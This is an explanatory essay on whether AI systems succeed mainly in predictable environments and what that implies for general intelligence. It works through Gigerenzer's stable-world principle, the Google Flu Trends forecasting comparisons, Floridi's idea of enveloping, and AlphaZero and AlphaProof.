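# Whether current AI depends on predictable environments, and what that implies for general intelligence

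## The argument and the distinctions it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as playing chess, translating a letter or driving a car. Its record has been uneven. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but in 2009 Google's program for tracking influenza from search queries badly underestimated the swine flu outbreak. Several philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists explain this unevenness by arguing that machines do well where their surroundings are stable and predictable, often because people have arranged them that way. Some of these critics conclude that a machine with general intelligence is very unlikely, or that nobody will ever build one.

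The reasoning has three steps:

1. AI succeeds mainly in predictable environments, meaning settings whose rules, possible events and statistics at the time of use resemble those for which people built or trained the system.
2. AI succeeds in those settings because they are predictable.
3. The world at large is not predictable in this way, so general AI is infeasible, or outright impossible.

The steps tend to arrive together, but it is quite possible to accept one and stop there.

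Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, lists chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* among the stable, well-defined problems on which complex algorithms have flourished. *Intelligence is not Artificial* extends the observation to daily life: people have made factories, subways and streets so orderly that a machine needs little intelligence to get along in them. Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that stability produced the success. Besides fixed rules, chess has a clear result at the end of each game, and a programmer can generate millions of practice games with little effort. If this easy practice was the main reason for the success, the remedy for a messy setting would be better practice material, and the messiness itself would matter much less. Gigerenzer himself names stability and large amounts of data together, so a case that has both cannot show which of them mattered.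 Separating them would require stable settings with little data and changing settings with plenty.

Someone may also grant that predictability explains the successes so far and still expect general AI. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training AI agents, takes roughly this position. It grants that earlier systems excelled in structured environments with fixed rules and objectives, and proposes giving agents an unending supply of new challenges during training so that they learn to deal with novelty itself. This may not work, but past systems may have depended on stable settings only because of how people trained them. Concluding that general AI is impossible therefore takes a further premise about what no training could supply. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) offer one in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they argue that human beings and their surroundings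 are complex systems for which nobody can obtain adequate mathematical models, with or without computers.

A person can also accept the conclusion without accepting the first two steps. For example, they may doubt general AI because they think the world will run short of energy for ever larger computers, and have no view about predictability.

### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a limited family of tasks. According to Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, if the context changes even a little, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure such a system to restore its performance. A general AI system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks and settings, including ones for which nobody prepared it.

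Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to place in this division. They learn from vast amounts of text, and a single model can do tasks as different as translating a poem, summarising a contract and finding the fault in a computer program. Goertzel calls them "closed-scope" because their range is wider than any one person's but limited to tasks that people have already exemplified on the Internet. He argues that human abilities have no such limit, since much of what the Internet now contains was beyond anybody a century ago.

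Chen, Belkin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the essay for their university, they require breadth (ability in several domains) and depth (strong performance within each), and find that current language models have as good a claim to general intelligence as individual people do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this mistakes success on tests for flexibility in new situations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the underlying point, made by the AI researcher François Chollet, that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general ability to reason. The two sides can therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the models have general intelligence.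 AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI gave no definition of AGI when they declared in September 2026 that it had arrived or was close.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) proposes judging a system's narrowness by who does the adapting, rather than by how many tasks the system can do. A system is narrow, relative to the context in which people use it, if a person must alter it from outside whenever a change of context calls for different behaviour. By this definition, a very capable system can be very narrow. Narrowness also comes in degrees, since a system that needs a hundred interventions is narrower than one that needs ten. Kriuk counts most language models as narrow because a person has to rewrite their instructions, retrain them or choose which documents they consult.

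The proposal is useful, but its verdict on language models depends heavily on counting a new instruction as an alteration of the model. Explaining a new assignment to an employee does not alter the employee. Humans also no longer do all the adapting. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's recent achievements the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and a person is unlikely to have stepped in at every obstacle.

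Kriuk's definition also shows why predictable settings provide poor evidence in this debate. Where the context never changes, nobody has to adapt anything, so a narrow system and a general one may behave alike. A machine's success there therefore shows neither that it is general nor that it would fail elsewhere.

Sources differ on how wide "very wide" must be. Genewein and colleagues ask for roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to both kinds of standard because people are themselves specialists. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other humans. They object to the word "general" more than to the prospect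 of very adaptable machines, but their argument does show the risk of setting the standard too high. If general intelligence meant success in every conceivable environment, step three would be true by definition, and people would fail the test too. As Goertzel observes, no real system with finite time and memory has unlimited generality.

### Three senses of "predictable"

A setting may be predictable because its rules are fixed and known, because its statistics are the same in training and in use, or because little in it happens by chance. Critics of AI seldom say which they mean, though a setting can be predictable in one of these ways but not another.

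Sameness of statistics is the sense with an exact counterpart in the theory of machine learning. A learning program looks for a function f that makes few errors on n examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. With ℓ as the penalty for a wrong answer, the average penalty on the examples is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Users care about the expected penalty on future cases, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. The standard guarantees that R̂ is a good guide to R assume that the examples and the future cases come from the same probability distribution. When they don't, which is called distribution shift, a low R̂ no longer guarantees a low R, as Landgrebe and Smith stress. They are right about this, but a system may still do well on the new cases if the patterns it learned carry over, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

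Chess has fixed, known rules and no randomness, but how often different positions occur can still change. A program that learned only from grandmasters' games will meet unfamiliar positions when it plays a beginner.

The weather is nearly the reverse. Its physical laws are fixed and well understood, and one July in a given place is usually much like another, yet nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow too quickly. Genewein and colleagues give the weather as an example of a system that may be impossible to simulate precisely enough, and they list the finite precision of measurement among the limits on even a superhuman machine. This limit applies equally to people, so it is no reason to think that machines in particular cannot be general.

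In the influenza case, the seasonal pattern changed. Google's engineers trained their program on data from 2003 to 2007, from which it learned that flu numbers are high in winter and low in summer. Swine flu broke that pattern when it struck in the spring of 2009, and the program's estimates were too low for months. Gigerenzer reports that one week's figure was still a decent guide to the next week's, so the numbers had not become wildly random.

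The critics' case is strongest when "predictable" is meant in the statistical sense, because there the theory makes an explicit assumption that the world can violate. Mathematics shows why the choice of sense matters. Genewein and colleagues include among AI's recent results a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be. The proof was new, although the rules of proof never change. The result therefore counts against the view that AI can only repeat what its training data contained, but not against the view that it needs fixed rules.

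*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a more general result. Its main theorem implies that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world in which it acts. If a setting is too open or too complicated for any agent to learn such a model, success on long tasks there cannot be guaranteed. This is probably the best support for the critics' reasoning from within AI research. But the result holds for any agent, natural or artificial, so using it against machines alone would require showing that people can learn models of the world that machines cannot.

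### Risk, uncertainty and a picnic

An older distinction from economics and decision theory applies across these senses. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, as in a lottery, from uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to know. The statistician Leonard Savage added the idea of a small world in 1954. Gigerenzer's *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (2019) gives Savage's definition of a small world as a pair (S, C), where S is a complete list of the possible future states, no two of which can occur together, and C is a complete list of the consequences of one's actions in each state. A situation for which nobody can draw up these lists is a large world.

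Savage's everyday example was a picnic. Suppose a family is deciding whether to go on one, only rain matters, and the probability of rain is 30 per cent. A dry picnic is worth 10 points, a wet one 0 and an afternoon at home 4. Going is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points, more than staying at home, so the family should go. This is a small world because the family can list everything that could happen, and it is a case of risk because the odds are known. Without the forecast it would still be a small world, but the odds would be unknown, which decision theorists call ambiguity.

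A real picnic can be disrupted by things the family didn't list. The road may be closed, wasps may find the jam, or two guests may not be speaking to each other. Any list the family makes will leave something out, but assigning probabilities that add up to one requires a complete list. Savage thought it ridiculous to plan a real picnic by working out every possibility in advance. The example also shows the difference between distribution shift and the large-world problem. A summer much wetter than the records is a distribution shift because it changes the odds of a state already on the list, while the closed road is a large-world problem because nobody had listed it.

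Savage's other example of a task beyond such planning was chess. Its rules fit on a page, but they allow about 10¹²⁰ different games, too many for any person or computer to list. So chess, the usual example of a problem suited to machines, is not a small world in Savage's sense. Machines can evidently succeed outside small worlds, at least when the difficulty is the number of known possibilities. The picnic is harder for them because people do not know what the possibilities are. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI testing: benchmarks, the field's standard tests, mostly measure competence in "closed worlds", whereas claims of AGI suggest an ability to navigate an open one.

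### Which limits, and how strict

"Ecological" has two unrelated meanings in this debate. Gigerenzer calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of the environment where someone uses it. An ecological limit in this sense comes from a poor fit between an agent and its surroundings, and no amount of electricity would remove it. *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity* uses the word for climate change, the exhaustion of resources and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. These could stop the construction of very large AI systems even in a perfectly predictable world, so evidence for one kind of limit is not evidence for the other.

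The argument also needs to distinguish limits on what is possible in principle from limits on what is feasible. Something is possible in principle if logic, mathematics and the laws of physics do not rule it out. It is feasible if people can achieve it with methods, resources and time they could realistically have. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that any sensible definition of AGI must describe something feasible. They reject definitions that demand strong performance on every computable task, because that is impossible with finite resources.

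Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, but in the terms just given, they are claiming that it is permanently infeasible. They accept that the brain is a physical system, and they do not maintain that its behaviour would defy computation if somebody had the right equations and starting values. They argue that nobody can get these for a brain of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in constant exchange with its environment. Their claim has to hold even for methods that nobody has yet thought of. Their opponents also need more than a proof that general intelligence is possible in principle, because such a proof does not establish how to build it.

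There are five competing views in this debate. Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data (the stable-world principle). The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that AI succeeds largely through "enveloping", in which people reshape surroundings so that machines of limited ability can function in them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that open environments make general AI permanently impossible, because the models it would need are unobtainable. Other critics expect energy, materials or the state of the biosphere to set the limit, regardless of what machines might be able to learn. Defenders of general AI reply to all of these critics that a general learner needs only some regularity in the world, and they have a formal measure of intelligence that covers both changing and fixed environments.

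## Gigerenzer's case that complex algorithms need stable conditions

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and former director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, studies heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use when they cannot calculate everything in advance. His stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in stable situations with plenty of data. He also says that human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. The principle compares complex algorithms with simple ones, as does most of his evidence. Because a computer can run either kind, this evidence bears more directly on what kind of machine to build than on whether machines can match people.

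Gigerenzer illustrates this with a thought experiment. A parent must decide whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen out of trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. With this case added, the record shows two accidents against twelve, so the river still looks safer. No sensible parent would reason like this, because the old record describes a river without a crocodile. If the neighbour had instead reported that her new Volvo had broken down, it would be one more case among several hundred cars and would deserve little weight. A statistician could judge the river's danger correctly by allowing in advance for the chance that it might change, but would have to think of the relevant changes beforehand, which is difficult in a large world.

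### Two reasons why a simple rule can win

In this argument, "complex" mostly means having many parameters, the numbers a program adjusts until its output fits past data. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, offers two explanations of how a rule with no parameters can predict better than a complex model.

One is the trade-off between bias and variance. Imagine drawing many sets of training data from the same population and fitting the model afresh to each. For a new case x with outcome y, the expected squared error of the prediction f̂(x) is

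E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − m(x))² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ²,

where m(x) is the true average outcome for such cases and σ² is noise that nobody can predict. The first term is the square of the bias, which is the distance between the model's average prediction and the truth. The second is the variance, or how much the prediction depends on which training data the modeller happened to get. Extra parameters tend to lower the bias and raise the variance, because a flexible model also fits accidents of the sample (overfitting). Suppose a rule of thumb has a bias of 0.3 and no variance, while a flexible model has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.15. Leaving the noise aside, the rule's expected squared error is 0.09 and the model's is 0.16, so the cruder method wins.

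This argument, however, applies even in a stable world if data are scarce, and more data will normally shrink the variance. By itself it shows that complex models need a lot of data, which is only part of the stable-world principle.

The other explanation does depend on change. The econometrician Jennifer Castle explains it most clearly, although she wrote as a critic. In a simple version of the example in Castle (2021), *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, a weekly figure fluctuates around an average μ with independent noise of variance σ², and the average suddenly jumps to μ*. A forecaster who keeps using the old average then has an expected squared error of (μ* − μ)² + σ² every week. A forecaster who always repeats last week's figure misses the jump once, and after that has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the noise from both weeks enters the forecast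 error. Repeating last week's figure is less accurate in stable periods, when the old average has an expected squared error of only σ², but more accurate after any jump larger than one standard deviation of the noise. More data from before the jump would not help the first forecaster, since they would only give a more precise estimate of an average that no longer holds.

### Google Flu Trends against a single number

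Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which missed the swine flu of 2009. People who feel ill often look up their symptoms, so Google's engineers hoped to estimate current flu levels from searches before the official figures came out. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, collects those figures from clinics every week. They measure the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness.

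The engineers started from 50 million search terms, tried 450 million different algorithms and kept a formula with 45 terms. On data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because correlation ignores constant errors. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The engineers also had millions of candidate terms but fewer than 300 weeks of training data, from 2003 to 2007, so some terms were bound to match the flu figures by chance.

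After the swine flu, Google released a new version in September 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the engineers developed it with data from the start of the outbreak and raised the number of search terms to about 160. The new version then erred in the opposite direction, overestimating flu-related visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than half. Google revised the program again in 2013 and 2014 and closed it in 2015.

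In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from his 2022 book, Gigerenzer blames instability in both the virus and people's search behaviour. Swine flu had unusual symptoms, such as diarrhoea, and infected more young people. Many people also searched for flu because they had heard about it in the news. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) add in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Google probably contributed to the instability by changing its own search engine.

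Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared this program with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the CDC's figure for last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's program by 0.38. As a share of the true figure, the average errors were 9 and 20 per cent. Predicting zero flu-related visits every week would have been wrong by about 1.8 points on average. The rule also had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the CDC's ten US regions.

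The swine flu explains little of this gap. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues left out the period before the first update, Google's average error was still 0.38 and the rule's was 0.19.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also describe a rule that managers at an airline and a clothing company used to treat customers as lost if they had bought nothing for nine months. In a test, the rule misclassified 23 per cent of the airline's customers and 17 per cent of the clothing company's, while a standard statistical model of purchasing misclassified 27 and 25 per cent. The two methods tied at an online music shop. This is decent evidence that simple rules should be the benchmark in volatile settings, and even Gigerenzer's critics agree with him about that.

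### What the rule could have known

The rule repeats last week's figure, so a forecaster can't use it until that figure is published. The CDC's reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday, and the agency publishes the result the following Friday, when the week being predicted is almost over. Until then, the newest official figure is for the week before last. Google, by contrast, updated its estimate daily.

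Katsikopoulos and colleagues state that they compare the rule's Friday prediction with Google's final estimate for the week, presumably from Saturday. The comparison is fair for someone who wants an estimate at the weekend, but it leaves out the advantage of Google's earlier estimates, which were the point of the service. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that people judged the program against goals it never had, since its developers proposed it as a supplement to official surveillance rather than a replacement.

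The official figures also change after publication, because some clinics report late. The averages of 0.20 and 0.38 come from the final, corrected figures, which nobody had at the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the figures as first published, for the weeks where these survive, and found average errors of 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. The rule's error was now 36 per cent smaller than Google's, rather than 47 per cent. A two-parameter regression, refitted every week, had a slightly lower average error than the rule, at 0.24, though the rule was closer in a typical week.

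The rule beat Google's program even under realistic conditions, but the two differed in more than complexity. The rule used the CDC's latest figure, while Google's engineers chose to have the program ignore the CDC's earlier reports when making its estimates. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the program did worse because its formula was complicated or because it left out the most useful number available.

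### Models that combine searches with recent cases

In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) tested whether Google Flu Trends could improve a model that estimated the current week's flu from previous weeks' official figures. They refitted the model every week to a short stretch of recent data. Between January 2010 and September 2013, adding Google's estimates cut the average error by 16.0 per cent when the model learned from the previous 32 weeks, and by 52.7 per cent when it learned from only the previous four. This period includes the two years when Google almost constantly overestimated flu. Its estimates remained useful even while they were badly wrong, because a model that keeps comparing them with official figures can learn to scale them down.

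Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, went further. Their model, ARGO, estimates this week's flu from the official figures of the previous 52 weeks and the current popularity of 100 search terms:

yₜ = μ + Σ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ,ₜ + noise,

where y is the (transformed) flu figure, j runs over the 52 weeks and Xᵢ,ₜ is the popularity of term i. That makes 153 numbers to fit, and ARGO refits all of them every week from only the latest 104 weeks of data. By the usual reasoning about variance this should be hopeless. It works because the fitting procedure penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero, so that on average only 14 search terms remain in use.

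Yang and colleagues also tested the "same as last week" rule. The table gives each method's average absolute error as a multiple of the rule's error.

| Method | March 2009–July 2015 | Swine flu, 2009 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 5.03 |
| Santillana's search model, refitted weekly | 1.05 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Regression on the last three weeks' figures | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
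| The same regression plus Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Over the whole period ARGO's error was about a third smaller than the simple rule's, and during the swine flu it was 42 per cent smaller. ARGO's estimates were too low when the outbreak began, because data from past seasons pulled them down, but by the following week the model had shifted weight from the seasonal pattern to the searches. These results call for some caution, because Yang and colleagues designed the model years later, already knowing what had happened. However, they restricted it to search terms chosen from data before the outbreak, and its accuracy barely changed when they used the CDC's unrevised figures.

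Google's respectable result for 2009 in the table may overstate its accuracy, since the archived estimates for those weeks could come from a version already trained on data from them. Its results in the last two flu seasons are stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues found that its errors were 11 per cent smaller than the rule's in 2013–14 and 23 per cent smaller in 2014–15, whereas Gigerenzer writes that the rule was more accurate in every year. Both statements may be correct, because the seasons in the ARGO study leave out the summer, when flu changes little from week to week and last week's figure is a good prediction.

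The model from Santillana (2014) reselects its search terms and updates itself every week, but over the whole period it did slightly worse than the simple rule, so refitting alone was not enough. ARGO added the seasonal record and the two-year window. Google's data does not always help, either. In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting* (2014), adding Google Flu Trends to the CDC's original figures reduced the error in only one of three seasons, and raised it from 0.30 to 0.45 points in 2012–13. Adding Twitter messages instead of Google Flu Trends reduced the error in all three seasons.

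*Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015) gives some support to Gigerenzer's case. It tested more flexible models than Google's that used only search data, with no recent case figures to correct them. One had about a quarter of Google's error in 2011–12 and a third in 2010–11, both ordinary flu seasons, but its error was larger than Google's in 2009–10, the swine flu season.

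### Simplicity or adaptability

Castle concludes that Gigerenzer and his co-authors have confused simplicity with adaptability. Repeating last week's figure works because it follows the latest level, and a complex model can do that too if its designers build it to. A simple rule can also adapt very slowly or not at all. For example, a forecast that flu is always at 2 per cent would never adjust to a change.

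The best evidence for her view comes from Katsikopoulos and colleagues themselves. They also tested a rule that predicts each week will match the same week a year earlier. Like the recency heuristic, this rule uses one number and no parameters, so by the argument from variance it should be just as reliable. But its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice that of Google Flu Trends, and it missed the swine flu. The recency heuristic's success therefore depended on using a recent number, since simplicity alone was not enough.

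Castle also notes that the recency heuristic cannot work while an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast will be 50 per cent too low every week. She adds that modellers can control overfitting. With 10,000 candidate variables and a test that lets through one irrelevant variable in 10,000, they would keep about one irrelevant variable on average.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) answer in *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that Google had already cut 50 million terms to 45 and failed anyway. They distinguish between testing a model on new cases from the same population and testing it on a different population, such as the future, where something entirely unforeseen can happen. Strict selection helps with the first kind of test but not with a shock. This seems right, but ARGO coped with the shock through frequent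 refitting and fresh case figures. They also accept hybrid models and grant that complex models have "regions of superior performance". This is a more modest position than the slogan that one data point can beat big data.

One of those regions is in flu forecasting. Gigerenzer himself reports a study in which no model beat the recency heuristic one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. Last week's level is less informative about more distant weeks, so knowing how past epidemics developed helps more. He also cites forecasts from February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual flu pattern. Exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent weeks more weight, was the best model in that period, and none of the more complex models consistently beat the heuristic. His advice still looks sound for short forecasts in disrupted times.

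### Language models

Gigerenzer applies the principle well beyond flu. In the book extract, he anticipates the objection that today's algorithms are far better than those of 2015, and answers that the principle holds for all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future. In his 2023 article, he describes models such as GPT-4 as basically counting which passages of words follow which. In a later interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, he says that they work by correlations between words, without understanding. He also counts translation among the stable tasks where AI succeeds. According to the episode's notes, he regards claims that AGI is imminent as marketing hype and thinks that the instability of the world, not just a lack of computing power, holds progress back.

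Having many parameters is not a good reason to expect language models to fail. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, point out that the classical trade-off between bias and variance does not describe some modern systems. A neural network can have enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, sometimes better than a smaller network. Researchers call this "benign overfitting" and call the renewed fall in error as networks grow "double descent". But these findings mostly concern new cases from the same population, so they weaken the argument from variance but not the argument from change.

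A language model's parameters, like Google's formula between updates, stay fixed until its developers train it again. Unlike that formula, the model can take in new kinds of information while in use. If it can open the CDC's website, for example, it could apply the recency heuristic. But access to current information is not enough. Google Flu Trends used new searches every day and still failed, because the relation between searches and illness had changed. ARGO recovered because it checked that relation against official figures every week. A language model would need similar feedback, and would have to use it, to detect that a familiar source had become misleading. No flu study tested whether a language model would do this.

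Much of what people ask language models to do isn't forecasting. Translating a program into another programming language, for example, doesn't depend on an unpredictable future, and the user can run the result to see whether it works. Evidence that complex models forecast flu badly is therefore of little use in judging how well language models do such work, even when the program is unfamiliar.

Gigerenzer's treatment of translation also exposes a weakness in the principle. Languages have no complete rulebook, they keep gaining words and usages, and people constantly write new sentences. If translation is still stable, then "stable" must mean something like "similar enough to the past for a trained model to work", and many other human tasks may be stable too. Critics could then call any task stable once a machine masters it, and the principle could never be proved wrong. Testing it requires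 identifying the unstable cases before looking at how the algorithms performed. The swine flu outbreak is such a case because it was plainly a break with the past, regardless of any program's results. Measured by average absolute error, ARGO's lead over the simple rule was larger during that outbreak than over the whole period.

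## Floridi's case that the world is being rebuilt to suit machines

Gigerenzer mostly takes the stability of a setting as given. Luciano Floridi, who directs a centre for digital ethics at Yale University, is more interested in where that stability comes from, and thinks people create it so that machines can work. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), he argued that machines are taking over more and more tasks because people keep making the world friendlier to them, not because the machines deal with the world intelligently. He concluded that existing technology does not lead towards full AI, any more than climbing a tree is progress towards reaching the moon.

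### The dishwasher and the warehouse

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. Engineers arrange a factory around that space so that the part to be welded always arrives within the robot's reach. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi extended the term to any surroundings that people reshape for a machine.

His usual example is the dishwasher. A person at a sink picks up a plate, sees where the food has stuck, scrubs there, and handles a wine glass more gently than a saucepan. A robot that washed dishes this way would need good vision and very good hands. A dishwasher needs neither, because its designers built a waterproof box with racks that hold the dishes roughly in place. The machine sprays hot water and detergent at everything for a set time, without finding each plate or judging whether it is dirty. The owner still has to scrape off the leftovers, load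 the racks and keep the wooden spoons out.

A robot warehouse applies the same idea to a whole building. Amazon put the goods on movable shelves, which low, flat robots lift and carry to a human worker, rather than starting with a robot that could walk the aisles, read labels and pick out items. The floor is level, markers on it let each robot work out its position, and people stay out of the robots' area. A robot then needs to do little more than follow a route across a grid without hitting the others, while the worker takes the items off the shelf.

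### Complexity and difficulty

In 2019 Floridi made the idea more precise by distinguishing a task's complexity from its difficulty. Complexity is the amount of computing the task takes, in steps and memory, and difficulty is the amount of skill it takes, by which he mainly means physical skill. He places each task between 0 and 1 on both scales. Turning on a light is low on both and ironing a shirt is high on both. Tying shoelaces takes few steps but nimble fingers, so it is simple but difficult. Washing dishes can take many steps but little skill, so it is complex but easy. By the same reasoning, football is simple but difficult, and chess is easy, since anyone can learn the rules in a few minutes, but very complex.

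Floridi claims that machines handle complexity extremely well and difficulty badly. He concludes that the way to succeed with AI is to redesign the surroundings so that a difficult task becomes a merely complex one, even if this adds a great deal of computing. For example, in 2017 the head of Adidas complained that no machine could put the lace into a shoe. A year earlier, Nike had launched a shoe that removed the need for nimble fingers by tightening itself with a sensor, a battery, a motor and a system of cables.

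The scheme is helpful, but its scale of difficulty is less solid than its scale of complexity. Computer scientists have a standard measure of complexity, whereas Floridi admits that the scale of difficulty needs some stipulation. He calls dishwashing easy because even a philosopher can do it, which measures difficulty by human ability. A robot at a sink would find a wet wine glass hard to handle, which is presumably why the successful machine is a box instead. *Intelligence is not Artificial* makes a similar contrast between a chess master's play, which is fairly easy to describe mathematically, and a waiter clearing a table, which is very hard to describe that way.

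The scheme is also hard to use against general AI. If difficulty is mainly a matter of physical skill, then proving a theorem, drafting a contract and debugging a program all count as complex rather than difficult, and Floridi expects machines to excel at complex tasks. His distinction explains quite well why robots have struggled with housework, but it gives little reason to expect a limit on mental work.

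### Rules that create a game and rules that restrain one

Enveloping concerns where a machine works. Floridi makes a parallel argument about how it learns, based on a distinction between two kinds of rules. Constitutive rules, such as those of chess, create the activity and settle exactly which moves are possible. Constraining rules, such as those of football, only limit an activity that already existed, since people kicked balls about before there were rules.

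A computer can produce real games of chess from the rules alone, but it can't produce real football that way, because the rules don't describe how a wet ball bounces or how a tired defender runs. A football simulation is useful for practice only to the extent that its programmers have modelled bodies, grass and weather accurately.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, demonstrates how much this matters. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and no human games at all. Its neural network takes a board position and produces two things: a list of probabilities **p** for the possible moves, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move the program runs 800 simulated lines of play, guided by the network, and the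 moves it explores most often give an improved list of probabilities **π**. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result z. The program then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network, and the process repeats.

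Nothing in this formula comes from a human player. The program uses the rules to work out which position follows each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. In nine hours, 5,000 specialised processors produced 44 million training games of chess. A 2018 encyclopedia of openings selected about 6.3 million games from the whole history of chess. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and lost none of the games in a 100-game match against it. Silver and colleagues obtained similar results in Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost the same settings, though they trained a separate copy of the program for each game.

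This helps explain why Gigerenzer's principle includes both stability and plentiful data. Where the rules are constitutive, the stability produces the data. The rules of chess never change, so every practice game is a real game of chess, and generating one takes only computing time.

If people can turn a process into a game with constitutive rules, Floridi expects AI to become the best player on the planet. He calls turning a process into a game "ludification", but he doesn't think AI strictly needs it. For example, nobody knows the rules by which a brain tumour grows, so no program can generate realistic tumours the way AlphaZero generated games. A program can still learn from scans of real patients. Floridi cites a DeepMind system that recommended referrals for eye disease at least as well as experts did, after training on only 14,884 scans.

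### Mathematics and code

AI has since advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, which fits Floridi's expectation well. The rules of formal proof are constitutive. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician can write a proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step, and only the steps it accepts are legal. Programming has a similar check, because a computer can run code and test whether it gives the right output.

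The system most like AlphaZero here is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, from ordinary language into the formal language Lean. AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal problems. For a particularly hard problem, it generates variants and trains on them. It was the first AI system to reach medal level in a leading mathematics competition.

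Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof needed a stock of problems that people had thought worth solving. A computer can apply the rules of logic forever and produce only true but pointless statements. In chess, an opponent that improves at the same rate keeps practice useful, but mathematics has no opponent, so developers have to find another source of good problems.

A more recent example is the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof by one of the company's models. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the announcement, reports that the proof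 holds in every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn round. Human mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025.

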